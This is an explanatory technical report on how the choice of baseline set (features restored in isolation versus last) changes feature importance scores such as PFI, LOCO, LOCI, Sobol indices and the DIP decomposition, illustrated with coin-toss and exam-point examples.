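# Perturbation baselines in feature importance: which features are restored first, and how that changes the scores

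## Perturbing a feature, restoring it, and the set it is restored to

Feature importance scores rank the inputs of a predictive model by how much they help it predict. A model is a function, usually fitted to past data by a computer, that turns a list of inputs, called features, into a prediction of some target. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use a data set of bicycle rentals that covers 731 days and has 12 features, including temperature, humidity, season and day of the week. They train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the number of rentals on a given day. A loss function measures the error of each prediction. Squared error, the loss used in most of what follows, is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over the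 population the data come from.

To find out how much the forest depends on temperature, an analyst can destroy the information in the temperature column, usually by shuffling it, and see how the loss changes. Each day receives the temperature of some other day, so the column keeps its spread of values but is no longer related to that day's rentals. Temperature is then a perturbed feature, and it becomes a restored one when its true values are put back. The difference in loss between the two states is a measure of its importance. Many methods are variations on this idea. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 that simulate the removal of features, and classifies them by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they condense the measurements into one score per feature. The scores discussed here measure loss. *xplainfi* (Burk,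 Ewald and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the software package of that name, describes such methods as removing the information in a feature and comparing the expected loss with and without it.

"With and without" doesn't specify the state of the other features, however. The bicycle model has eleven others, each either perturbed or intact when temperature gets its true values back. Restoring temperature may add a great deal if season is still perturbed, but little if season is intact, because season already gives a fair idea of how warm the day was. The features that already have their true values when temperature is restored form the baseline set, written B, and an importance score is incomplete unless B is stated.

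### The value of a set of features

For any set S of features, the value function v(S) is the reduction in expected loss when only the features in S are available, compared with none. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, write it as a difference between two errors:

v(S) = (expected loss of the best constant prediction) − (expected loss of the best prediction from the features in S)

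With no features at all, the best anyone can do is to predict the same number every time, so v of the empty set is 0. The marginal contribution of a feature j over a baseline set B is then

v(B ∪ {j}) − v(B),

where B ∪ {j} means the set B with j added to it. Under this definition a marginal contribution is never negative, because the best predictor can always ignore a feature that does not help.

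For squared error, v has a convenient closed form. The best constant prediction is the mean of the target Y, and its expected squared error is the variance of Y. The best prediction from S is the mean of Y given the values of the features in S, and its expected squared error is whatever variance remains once those values are fixed. The difference between these two errors is the variance of the conditional mean:

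v(S) = Var(E[Y | S]).

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) calls this quantity the predictive power of S. Dividing it by the variance of Y gives the share of variance explained.

These definitions assume the best possible prediction from the restored features, and this report does the same until the section on filling in the features that are not restored. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes a universal value function, which allows any predictor, from a model-based one, which measures how well a particular fitted model performs when it has only the features in S. The two coincide in some cases, such as squared error with a model that equals the true conditional mean, provided that the analyst averages over the missing features using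 their conditional distribution given the available ones. With real data nobody has the best predictor, so an estimate of v reflects the shortcomings of the model used in its place. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish this model error from the estimation error that comes from evaluating on a limited sample.

### An example with coins

A small artificial case makes it possible to compute every score by hand. Toss four fair coins, A, B, C and D, each worth +1 or −1, independently of one another. Let A′ be an exact copy of A. The five features are A, A′, B, C and D, and the target is

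Y = 2A + BC + D.

B by itself always means the baseline set, so the coin is always called "coin B". The only exception is the product BC, which is coin B times coin C.

Each coin has mean 0 and variance 1. The product BC is also +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its variance is 1 too. The three terms of Y are uncorrelated, so the variance of Y is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. This is the expected squared error for someone who knows none of the coins and always predicts 0.

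| Features available | Best prediction of Y | Expected squared error | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A | 2A | 2 | 4 |
| A′ | 2A′ | 2 | 4 |
| A and A′ | 2A | 2 | 4 |
| coin B | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| coin B and C | BC | 5 | 1 |
| D | D | 5 | 1 |
| all five | 2A + BC + D | 0 | 6 |

The scores for coin B and for C are zero because neither coin alone helps predict the product BC. If coin B shows +1, then BC equals C, which is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the best guess at the product is still 0. The same holds if coin B shows −1. Someone who has both coins can predict the product perfectly.

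Because the terms of Y do not overlap, the table extends to any set of features by addition. The value of a set is 4 if it contains A, A′ or both, plus 1 if it contains both B and C, plus 1 if it contains D. So v(A, D) and v(A, A′, D) are both 5.

Ewald and colleagues treat the two difficult parts of this example separately. In one case, the target is the exclusive-or of two fair coins (1 when exactly one coin is 1), so neither coin predicts anything without the other. In another, a slightly noisy copy of a feature predicts the target well but adds nothing to the original. In this example, B and C are the coins, with the exclusive-or written in ±1 form, and A′ is the copy without the noise. D is included for contrast because it adds 1 to any set that lacks it.

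### Direct importance over a baseline

The value function describes what the best predictor could do with a set of features. To score the inputs of one given model, König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, define direct importance. They separate a variable, meaning the real-world quantity, from a feature, meaning the place where its value enters the model. Direct importance concerns features only: the analyst changes what goes into the model and leaves the world as it is. (Its counterpart, associative importance, uses a variable's information to reconstruct every input that depends on it.)

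Let K be the features of interest, B the baseline set, and R all the remaining features. A tilde marks features that carry perturbed values. In this notation, slightly simplified from the original, the direct importance of K over the baseline B is

DI(K | B) = E[ L( g(B, K̃, R̃), Y ) ] − E[ L( g′(B, K, R̃), Y ) ].

L is the loss, E is the average over the population, and g and g′ are the prediction functions before and after K is restored. DI(K | B) is the drop in expected loss when K is restored to its true values, given that the features in B already have theirs and all others remain perturbed.

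König and colleagues allow g and g′ to be either both the original model f, which receives the perturbed values as if they were real, or both averaged versions of f, which take the mean prediction over all the values the perturbed features might have had. The calculation below uses averaged predictions for coin B over the baseline set {C}, with a model that has learned the coin example perfectly and computes f = 2A + BC + D.

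1. Perturb everything. Each row of data receives the five coin values of some unrelated row. The definition requires the perturbed values to keep their joint distribution, so the perturbed A and A′ still match each other, but nothing in the row bears on Y any more.
2. Restore the baseline set by putting back the true value of C.
3. Record the loss. Averaged over the coins that are still perturbed, the prediction is 0, and the expected squared error is 6.
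4. Restore the feature of interest by putting back the true value of coin B. A, A′ and D stay perturbed.
5. Record the loss again. The averaged prediction is now BC, and the expected squared error is 5.
6. Subtract: 6 − 5 = 1.

If the baseline set had been empty, coin B would have been restored while C was still perturbed. The averaged prediction would have been 0 both before and after restoring B, so the score would have been 0. Both calculations use the same model, data and loss.

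These numbers agree with the marginal contributions from the table, v(coin B, C) − v(C) = 1 and v(coin B) − v(none) = 0. The agreement depends on the coins being independent, and it fails for A′. The model never uses A′, so restoring it changes no prediction and its direct importance is 0 over every baseline. But v(A′) is 4, because the value function measures what somebody could predict from A′, whether or not this model uses it.

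Two widely used quantities are special cases of the definition. The first is permutation feature importance (PFI), the rise in a fixed model's loss when one column is shuffled. If K is a single feature k, B is all the other features, and the original model is used throughout, then PFI is the difference between the first term, where only k is perturbed, and the second, where nothing is. The other quantity is the value function v(S) in its marginal form, which averages over the missing features without regard to the available ones. The definition gives v(S) when B is empty, K is any set S, and predictions are averaged. SAGE, a method by Covert and colleagues, combines value functions of this kind over many sets.

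These two quantities differ in the prediction function as well as the baseline set, so a disagreement between them can't be attributed to the baseline set alone. For example, coin D's marginal contribution is 1 over every possible baseline, but its PFI is 2. A shuffled D differs from the true one in half of all rows, where the prediction is off by 2 and the squared error is 4, so the average loss rises by 2. The extra 1 comes from feeding random values into the model instead of averaging over them. A fair test of the baseline keeps the choice of g and g′ fixed and changes only B.

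### What a nonzero score establishes

König and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that, for any baseline set B, if the direct importance DI(K | B) is not zero, then K is causal for the model. This means that changing only the values of K changes the prediction for at least some inputs. They prove the contrapositive: if the model's output never depends on K, the prediction is the same whether K holds perturbed or true values, so the two expected losses are equal and their difference, DI(K | B), is zero.

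A feature can have a direct importance of 0 over one baseline set even if the model uses it. Coin B, for example, has a direct importance of 0 over the empty baseline, yet the model multiplies by it in every prediction. Anyone who wants to drop features because of such zeros therefore needs to check other baselines as well.

Another condition in the proposition is that the model must respond to K under the product of three separate distributions, one each for B, K and the rest. This product includes every combination of values that could arise from drawing the three groups independently, and some of these never occur in real data. For instance, restoring only A places a true A next to an A′ from another row, and the two disagree half the time. A model that is sensitive to K only in such impossible rows can still get a nonzero score.

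Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which this happens. Let Y and X₁ be independent standard normal variables, let X₂ be an exact copy of X₁, and let the model predict X₁ − X₂. On real data the prediction is always 0, and the expected squared error is 1, the variance of Y. Shuffling X₁ breaks the match with its copy, so the prediction becomes noise with variance 2 and the error rises to 3. The PFI of X₁ is therefore 2, even though X₁ is unrelated to the target and never changes the prediction on real data. This is consistent with Proposition 1, since the formula contains X₁, but it shows that a high score can reflect only the formula. The same problem arose when they fitted a linear model with pairwise interactions to simulated data containing a feature and its near-copy, both unrelated to the target. The fit included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which cancelled on the original data, but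 PFI rated both features as relevant.

The same case shows why the proposition says "nonzero" and not "positive". When all features are perturbed and the original model is used, the perturbed X₁ and X₂ come from the same unrelated row, so they still match, the prediction is 0 and the error is 1. Restoring X₁ alone breaks the match and raises the error to 3, which gives a direct importance of −2. X₁ therefore scores +2 over one baseline set and −2 over the other, with the same model and prediction function. Marginal contributions under v cannot be negative, but direct importance computed with a fixed model can, so a negative value does not necessarily indicate sampling noise or a bug.

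### Two terms with more than one meaning

Much of the literature uses "baseline" for something other than a set of features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) study attribution methods, which mark the pixels of an image that matter most to a classifier. A common test of such a method replaces the marked pixels step by step and tracks how fast the classifier's output falls. These researchers use "baseline" for the replacement (zeros, the mean, random noise, a blurred patch). They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. This important result concerns the reference value, which is the content of a perturbed feature, whereas the baseline set concerns which features are perturbed.

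Any calculation needs both a reference value and a baseline set, and the two can vary independently. With an empty baseline set, the perturbed coins could all be set to 0 or to random draws. With 0 as the reference value, the baseline set could be empty or contain every feature except the one of interest. An analyst who writes only "we used a zero baseline" has specified the value given to the perturbed features but not which features were perturbed. The word "baseline" has other uses too. Burk and colleagues measure performance against a "featureless baseline", which is a constant prediction, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use "baselines" for the older kinds of model they compare with newer ones.

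The phrase "in isolation" causes more trouble because it has two opposite meanings. It can mean restoring one feature while every other feature stays perturbed, so that the baseline set is empty, or perturbing one feature while every other feature stays intact, so that the baseline set contains all the others. Covert and colleagues clearly intend an empty baseline when they contrast features introduced in isolation with features introduced into a larger set. König and colleagues use both meanings. Just before the definition, they describe DI(K) without a stated baseline as the gain from restoring K in isolation, starting from full perturbation. In a footnote a page or so earlier, they use the second meaning, warning that if two features contribute through an interaction and each is considered only in isolation, both receive the credit for the interaction.

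Restoring either coin B or coin C alone does not raise v, so on the main text's reading neither coin gets any credit for the product BC. Perturbing either one alone lowers v from 6 to 5, so each gets the full credit of 1. The footnote is therefore correct if an analyst perturbs features one at a time, but not if the analyst restores them one at a time. A later passage in the same paper returns to the main text's usage, stating that introducing a feature in isolation cannot restore its interactions because the other features remain perturbed.

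Some papers avoid the problem by naming the two conditions separately. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes a method by Oh (2022) that runs a classifier under two conditions. In the first, labelled as the target feature "alone", every other feature is shuffled. In the second, labelled "the rest without" the target feature, only that feature is shuffled. When a paper doesn't label the conditions, readers have to infer what "in isolation" means from the procedure. It means an empty baseline set if the comparison starts with every feature perturbed, and a baseline set of all the other features if it starts with an intact data set and a single shuffled column.

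## Restoring a feature in isolation or last

The smallest baseline set is empty, and the largest contains every feature except the feature of interest, j. In either case, an analyst can use a single fitted model or fit new ones, which gives four standard procedures. Below, p is the number of features.

### In isolation

With a fixed model, the steps are:

1. Fit the model once on all features, and keep some data aside for evaluation.
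2. Work out the model's average prediction, and record the loss from predicting that number for every row. This is the state in which every feature is perturbed.
3. Restore feature j. For each row, keep the true value of j, fill in the other features from a number of randomly chosen rows, and average the resulting predictions.
4. Record the loss of the averaged predictions and subtract it from the loss in step 2.

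For the coin model, f = 2A + BC + D, this gives 4 for A, 1 for D and 0 for the other three. Some analysts skip the averaging and feed the model one random row at a time. The starting loss is then 12 instead of 6, because the random prediction's variance of 6 is added to the target's. A then scores 8 and D scores 2.

The refitting version needs no perturbed values at all. Burk and colleagues call it leave-one-covariate-in, or LOCI.

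1. Record the loss of a constant prediction, usually the mean of the training data.
2. Fit a new model with feature j as its only input.
3. Record the new model's loss on the same evaluation data and subtract it from the loss in step 1.

A model fitted on A′ alone predicts 2A′, so A′ now scores 4, the same as A. With a good enough learner, LOCI estimates v of the feature on its own.

But single-feature models may need their own tuning. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen simulated targets made up only of products of independent features, plus noise, so every true score in isolation is 0. They added up the absolute values of the estimated scores and divided by the variance of the target. The result averaged about 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 for TabICLv2, two pretrained models for tabular data, but between 1.7 and 6.5 for three kinds of boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The boosted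 trees reused settings chosen for the full set of features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen warn that this can make a single-feature model overfit so much that it predicts worse than a constant and gets a negative score.

### Last

PFI keeps the model fixed. It starts from intact data, but the comparison is the same as restoring the shuffled feature last.

1. Fit the model on all features and record its loss on the evaluation data.
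2. Shuffle column j and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered data and record the loss.
4. Subtract the loss in step 1. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) replaces the shuffle with a second fit.

1. Fit the model on all features and record its loss on the evaluation data.
2. Delete column j from the training data and fit a new model by the same procedure.
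3. Record the new model's loss and subtract the loss in step 1.

The four procedures differ considerably in how much computation they need. In the table, M is the number of rows used to fill in the missing features, R is the number of shuffles, and a pass is one prediction for every row of the evaluation data.

| Procedure | Baseline set | Models to fit | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, in isolation | empty | 1 | pM + 1 |
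| LOCI | empty | p, with one feature each | p + 1 |
| PFI | all other features | 1 | pR + 1 |
| LOCO | all other features | p + 1 | p + 1 |

For the bicycle data, with 12 features, 100 fill-in rows and 50 shuffles, the fixed model needs 1,201 passes in isolation and 601 for PFI. LOCO needs only 13 passes but also 13 fits, and fitting usually takes the most computation. An analyst who uses several splits of the data has to repeat every fit for each split. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for choosing features, refits its LOCO model once per feature for each split and describes the method as computationally demanding on data with many features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran LOCO on only some of the features in their simulations with 50 features and 200 observations.

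### The coins at both ends

The value function v from the first section gives both scores for every coin. A coin's score in isolation is v of that coin alone. Its score when restored last is v of all five features, which is 6, minus v of the other four.

| Feature | In isolation | Last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| A′ | 4 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| coin B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 3 |

A and A′ rank highest when restored in isolation and lowest when restored last. Coins B and C show the reverse pattern. Only D has the same score in both columns, because it is independent of the other coins and its effect on the target is a separate term. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that the two definitions agree only in very special cases, such as an additive target with independent features.

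Neither column adds up to 6, the total to be explained. In isolation, A and A′ each receive 4 for the same information, which raises the sum by 4. The product BC contributes nothing because neither of its coins predicts anything alone, which lowers the sum by 1. The sum is therefore 6 + 4 − 1 = 9. A third copy of A would add another 4 without making the target any easier to predict.

When each feature is restored last, the 4 units that A and A′ share go to neither, since the other copy is already in place. The product BC now counts twice, once for coin B and once for C, because removing either coin removes its contribution. The sum is therefore 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. If the target contained a product of three coins, each of the three would receive full credit for it.

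### What refitting changes

LOCO reproduces the right-hand column of the table if its models fit perfectly. For f = 2A + BC + D, PFI instead gives 8 for A, 0 for A′, and 2 each for B, C and D. The scores for B, C and D are twice their LOCO values, for the reason given earlier for D. A scores 8 under PFI but 0 under LOCO because a refitted model can use A′ in place of A, while the fixed model still uses the shuffled A.

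PFI also depends on which of several equally good models the fitting procedure finds. The model A + A′ + BC + D makes the same predictions on real data as f, but its PFI scores for A and A′ are 2 and 2 instead of 8 and 0. Neither score is zero, even though the features are perfect copies. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues more generally that if a model uses two correlated inputs, the permutation score of each need not fall to zero as the correlation approaches 1.

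In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) derive formulas for both scores in linear regression. Each feature is its own independent source plus a share Δ of every other feature's source, so the features are independent at Δ = 0 and nearly identical when Δ is close to 1. Measured in squared error, the PFI of a feature with coefficient β is 2β² times its variance. (For A, this is 2 × 2² × 1 = 8.) LOCO shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − Δ)². With three features and coefficients of 1, raising Δ from 0 to 0.5 moves PFI from 2 to 3 and LOCO from 1 to 0.36. PFI rises only because the mixing increases each feature's variance.

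The LOCO formula rests partly on a conjecture, but it closely matched results from simulated linear regressions with 20 to 2,000 observations. Random forests followed the same trends less exactly. For instance, their PFI was well below the formula's value when the features were independent.

PFI and LOCO can differ widely for the same feature. *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) reports a permutation score of 0.5312, or 80.1% of the total, for redshift, the stretching of an object's light towards longer wavelengths. Yet macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, is 0.9830 for the model with redshift and 0.9542 for a model built without it. Shuffling redshift badly harms the model that relies on it, but a model that never had redshift does almost as well. Someone deciding whether to keep collecting redshifts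 needs LOCO, because it measures whether anything else can take the feature's place, while PFI measures only how much the model relies on it.

The same classifier has three features that describe an object's size and shape. They score 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 when shuffled one at a time, a total of 0.0007, but 0.0021 when shuffled together. Their joint score rises to 0.1422 in the classifier without redshift. The joint score also exceeds the sum in the coin model A + A′ + BC + D. A and A′ score 2 each when shuffled separately but 8 when shuffled together, because no intact copy remains to keep the prediction partly right.

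Ewald and colleagues applied PFI and LOCO to the random forest for bicycle rentals. Both methods placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of data collection among the six most important features, but they ranked these features differently. Shuffling creates unrealistic rows, which can cause some of the disagreement between such scores. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) addresses this problem by restricting which values can be swapped.

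### What a zero leaves open

Coin B scores 0 in isolation and A scores 0 when restored last, yet both help to predict the target. An analyst who drops every feature with a LOCO score of 0 would delete both A and A′ and lose 4 of the 6 units. Deleting one feature and then recomputing the scores is safer, because once A′ is gone, A scores 4 when restored last.

A feature that scores 0 both in isolation and when restored last can still score above 0 when restored after only some of the other features. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example with the target Y = ZW + noise, where Z and W are independent standard normal variables. A third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z and has correlation ρ with it. All three score 0 in isolation. When restored last, Z scores 1 − ρ², W scores 1 and Q scores 0. But if the baseline set is {W}, Q adds ρ², because it stands in for the missing Z. With ρ = 0.9, Q adds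 0.81 to that baseline, while Z scores only 0.19 when restored last, compared with 1 for W, although Z and W have identical roles in the formula.

These zeros concern what a feature could contribute to the best prediction. A given model can still use a feature that scores 0, so the converse of Proposition 1 of König and colleagues fails. Coin B was an example for the empty baseline set. An example for the last position is a model that predicts f + 0.5E, where E is an unrelated fifth coin. The extra term makes every prediction wrong by 0.5 both before and after the analyst shuffles E, so the PFI of E is exactly 0.

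The choice of loss can also produce zero scores. Ewald and colleagues describe a target whose mean depends on X₂ and whose spread depends on X₁. Under squared error the best prediction is X₂, so X₁ scores 0 even though it carries information about the target's spread. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because it scores the whole predicted distribution. With cross-entropy and optimal models, a LOCI score of 0 implies that the feature and the target are independent, and a LOCO score of 0 implies that they are independent given all the other features. Neither result rules out the cases of A and coin B, because each covers only one baseline set.

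### Correlated features in the last position

Restoring a feature last affects the scores of strong features that resemble each other. The clearest recent example comes from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a data set. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm in which each candidate solution is a set of constructed features, such as the square of an input. A ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, combines these features into a prediction. The algorithm alters the features at random, which can ruin a good one, so it undoes some of the changes, more often for features with high importance scores.

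One of the scores they tried is the drop in R², the share of variance explained, when they remove a feature and refit the regression. This is LOCO on the R² scale. They call it "marginal contribution", although it is the marginal contribution over only one baseline set, the largest. To test it, they built a small artificial data set with three features:

- f₁ = s + a little noise
- f₂ = s + a little independent noise
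- f₃, which is independent of the other two

The target is 5f₁ + 5f₂ + 2.5f₃ plus noise. The features f₁ and f₂ carry a stronger signal than f₃, but both received lower scores.

This follows from the definitions whenever the noise in f₁ and f₂ is small. Suppose s and f₃ have variance 1 and the two noise terms have variance 0.01. Without f₁, the refitted regression uses f₂ instead, and the expected squared error rises by only about 0.5. Without f₃, it rises by 2.5² = 6.25. Restored in isolation, f₁ scores about 100 and f₃ scores 6.25. When each is restored last, f₁ outranks f₃ only if the noise variance exceeds roughly 13% of the variance of s.

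The damage was small on real problems. Zhang and colleagues ran their algorithm 30 times on each of 98 benchmark data sets. Protection guided by the refitted score gave significantly better test results than no protection on 58 data sets and worse results on 6. Protection guided by the absolute values of the regression coefficients, which do not require refitting, was better on 56 and worse on 3. Compared directly, each score did better on 5 data sets and they tied on the other 88. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters only modestly for this purpose. An algorithm that needs only a rough guide to what it should keep can evidently tolerate a wrong ranking that would mislead someone reading the scores as a description of the data.

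Ewald and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with 10,000 observations. The target depended on X₄, X₅ and their product, and X₄ was a slightly noisy copy of X₃. LOCI marked X₃, X₄ and X₅ as important, while LOCO marked only X₅. Neither list matches the formula for the target, which contains X₄ but not X₃. X₃ can replace X₄ almost completely, although X₄ should keep a small LOCO score because the copy is imperfect.

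Real features can overlap in this way too. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing a machine-learning model for a given task, reports that a model's name and text description each contribute significantly in isolation. Each adds less when the system already has the other, so removing one at a time understates how much they matter.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports that most LOCO-based methods "underestimate the importance of the correlated features" in simulations repeated 100 times. LOCO is meant to measure what a feature adds to all the others, and that amount is small when the feature is nearly a copy of another. The score is an underestimate if the analyst wants to measure the feature's whole contribution.

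Estimation can also add errors. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared LOCO scores with the exact value each feature adds when restored last, in 48 simulated settings with 50 repetitions each. When the target consisted only of products and noise, the average rank correlation between estimated and true scores, where 1 means the same order, was 0.73 to 0.75 for the pretrained models and 0.65 to 0.71 for the boosted trees. In such cases, small differences in rank are weak evidence, even when the analyst has chosen the right baseline set.

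### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output varies with its inputs, has a matching pair of scores. They are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol′ and describe the variance of the output M of a model with inputs X₁ to Xₚ. The first-order index of input j is

S_j = Var(E[M | X_j]) / Var(M),

and the total index is

T_j = E[Var(M | X₋ⱼ)] / Var(M),

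where X₋ⱼ stands for all inputs except X_j. The first-order index is the share of variance that X_j explains in isolation. The total index is the share that remains unknown when every other input is known. Sobol indices do not involve the true outcome, only the model's output. If the model makes the best possible prediction under squared error, however, the numerators are exactly the scores in isolation and last.

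The usual interpretation assumes that the inputs are independent, which is true of the coin example once A′ is removed. The first-order indices of A, coin B, C and D are then 4/6, 0, 0 and 1/6, which add up to 5/6. The total indices are 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 7/6. For independent inputs, the first-order indices always add up to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1. *Modeling late-time sensitivity to initial conditions in Boussinesq Rayleigh-Taylor turbulence* (2025) explains that this is because an interaction between two inputs counts in the total index of both. More generally, *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) states that first-order indices omit interactions and total indices count each interaction once for every input in it. An input whose total index exceeds its first-order index must therefore take part in an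 interaction. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends using this rule to detect interactions.

With A′ back in the example, the first-order indices add up to 9/6 and the total indices to 3/6. If the inputs were independent, the first sum would be at most 1 and the second at least 1. The total index of A is 0, below its first-order index of 4/6, which is also impossible with independent inputs. Analysts can still compute the indices in such cases, but *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) cautions that they can no longer be interpreted as shares of variance. The total index still has one meaning, which *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) uses for dependent inputs. It is the relative error that remains when the model is approximated as well as possible without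 the input. LOCO measures the same thing, but with the true outcome in place of the model's output.

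## Why the two scores differ

The formula for the coin target explains why A scores lower when restored last than in isolation, and why coin B scores higher. An analyst with real data has no such formula and sees only the scores. The gap itself has a simple form. Write "rest" for all the features except j, and let LOCO(j) be the exact value that refitting estimates. Then

LOCO(j) = v(all) − v(rest) = v(j) + Ψ(j, rest), where

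Ψ(j, rest) = v(all) − v(j) − v(rest).

The cooperative impact Ψ is how much more, or less, j and the rest predict together than the sum of what each predicts separately. It is −4 for A and A′, +1 for coin B and C, and 0 for D. With only two features, the rest is the other feature, so both have the same gap.

A negative impact means that redundancy outweighs everything else, but it does not rule out interactions. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attributions* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2025) introduces a decomposition named DIP to separate the causes. It is the published version of the 2024 paper that calls v predictive power.

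### Interaction surplus and dependence

DIP compares two predictors. One is f*, the best prediction of the target from all features. The other is the best prediction that has the form

g = g_j + g_rest,

where g_j depends only on feature j and g_rest depends only on the others. The part g_rest may contain any interactions among the other features, but no term in g combines them with j. The difference h = f* − g is the pure interaction. For coin B, g is 2A + D and h is BC.

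König and colleagues prove that h averages to zero for every value of j, and also for every combination of values of the rest. The pure interaction therefore adds nothing to v(j) or v(rest), and its whole variance goes into the cooperative impact:

Ψ(j, rest) = Var(h) − Dep(j, rest), where

Dep(j, rest) = Var(E[g_j | rest]) + Var(E[g_rest | j]) + 2Cov(g_j, g_rest).

Var(h) is the interaction surplus, which cannot be negative. Dep is the main-effect dependence. Its two variances together make up the cross-predictability, which measures how well j and the rest can predict each other's main effects. Cross-predictability can't be negative either, so it can only lower the last score relative to the isolated one. The covariance term is positive if values that tend to occur together push the target in the same direction, and negative if they push it in opposite directions.

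Expanding the three values in Ψ gives the formula. The covariance term appears once in each value, because a predictor that has only one side picks up part of the other side's effect through their correlation. Subtracting v(j) and v(rest) from v(all) therefore leaves one covariance term with a minus sign. The cross-predictability appears only in the two subtracted values.

If j is independent of the other features, Dep is zero. Dep can also be zero when j is very strongly correlated with them. In an example by König and colleagues, two features are two-digit numbers that share their first digit but have independent last digits, and the target is the sum of the last digits. The features have a correlation of 0.99, yet each scores 8.25 whether it is restored alone or last, because the digit they share doesn't affect the target. Correlations between features are therefore a poor guide to which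 scores will change with the baseline set.

### Estimating the terms

For one feature j, the procedure is:

1. Set some data aside for testing, and fit a full model on all features.
2. Fit a second model on j alone.
3. Fit a third model on the rest.
4. Fit the additive model g to the target, with interactions allowed among the rest but not between j and the rest.
5. Record the squared error of all four models on the test data, along with the error of a constant prediction.
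6. Subtract the full model's error from the error of g. The difference estimates the interaction surplus.
7. Compute v for the first three models and combine the values into Ψ.
8. Subtract Ψ from the interaction surplus to get Dep.
9. Compute twice the covariance of g's two parts over the test rows. Subtract this from Dep to get the cross-predictability.

The appendix of the 2024 version gives step 8 as Ψ minus the surplus instead of the surplus minus Ψ. This contradicts the theorem and would reverse the sign of Dep.

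Steps 2 to 4 are the three extra fits, and replacing j with a group of features does not add more. An analyst who has already run LOCI and LOCO has the models from steps 2 and 3 and only needs to fit g. Decomposing the LOCO score of every feature takes 3p + 1 fits, or 37 for the bicycle data, compared with 13 for LOCO alone. König and colleagues provide code for the procedure in the *DIP Decomposition Package (dipd)* on PyPI, the Python package index.

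### Three exam examples

König and colleagues illustrate the terms with students' exam points. Each feature is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The table lists the scores for the two features in the same order as the first column.

| Features | In isolation | Last | Interaction surplus | Cross-predictability | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework, long study | 9 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
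| Homework, review session | 2.25 and 0 | 3 and 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 | −2 |
| Homework, long study (either one is enough) | 9 and 9 | 6 and 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In the first row, the features record whether a student did the homework and whether the student studied for at least ten hours. They agree for 75% of students, and each adds 4 points. If we know only whether a student did the homework, we predict 6 points more for a student who did than for one who did not. Of these, 4 come from the homework and 2 from the greater chance that the student also studied for at least ten hours. The variance of this prediction is 36 × 0.25 = 9. Both features together explain 12, so each adds only 3 when the other is already known. The gap of 3 − 9 = −6 is entirely due to the dependence between the features.

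The review session in the second row adds 2 points, and homework again adds 4. But students who did their homework tend to skip the session, and only 25% of students did both or neither. A quarter of those who attended did the homework, so their average is 2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3 points. Three quarters of those who skipped the session did the homework, so their average is also 4 × 0.75 = 3. Attendance alone therefore doesn't help predict the points, but once homework is known, it explains another 0.75. The formula for the points contains no interaction, so a positive gap doesn't prove that there is one.

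The third row uses homework and long study again, but now a student who does either or both gets 8 points more than one who does neither. The isolated scores and the dependence are the same as in the first row. The interaction surplus of 3 offsets half of the dependence, so the gap is −3 instead of −6. Anyone who looked only at the drop from 9 to 6 would see mild redundancy and miss the interaction.

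The size of a pure interaction also depends on how the features are distributed. If homework and long study were independent but students earned points by the same rule, each feature would score 4 in isolation and 8 when restored last. The gap would be +4 instead of −3, and all of it would be interaction surplus.

### Suppression

The review session is an example of suppression, in which a feature that predicts little or nothing by itself improves a prediction made from other features. *Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation* (2021) notes that some writers call this "enhancement", and Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley* that older definitions of a suppressor partly contradict each other.

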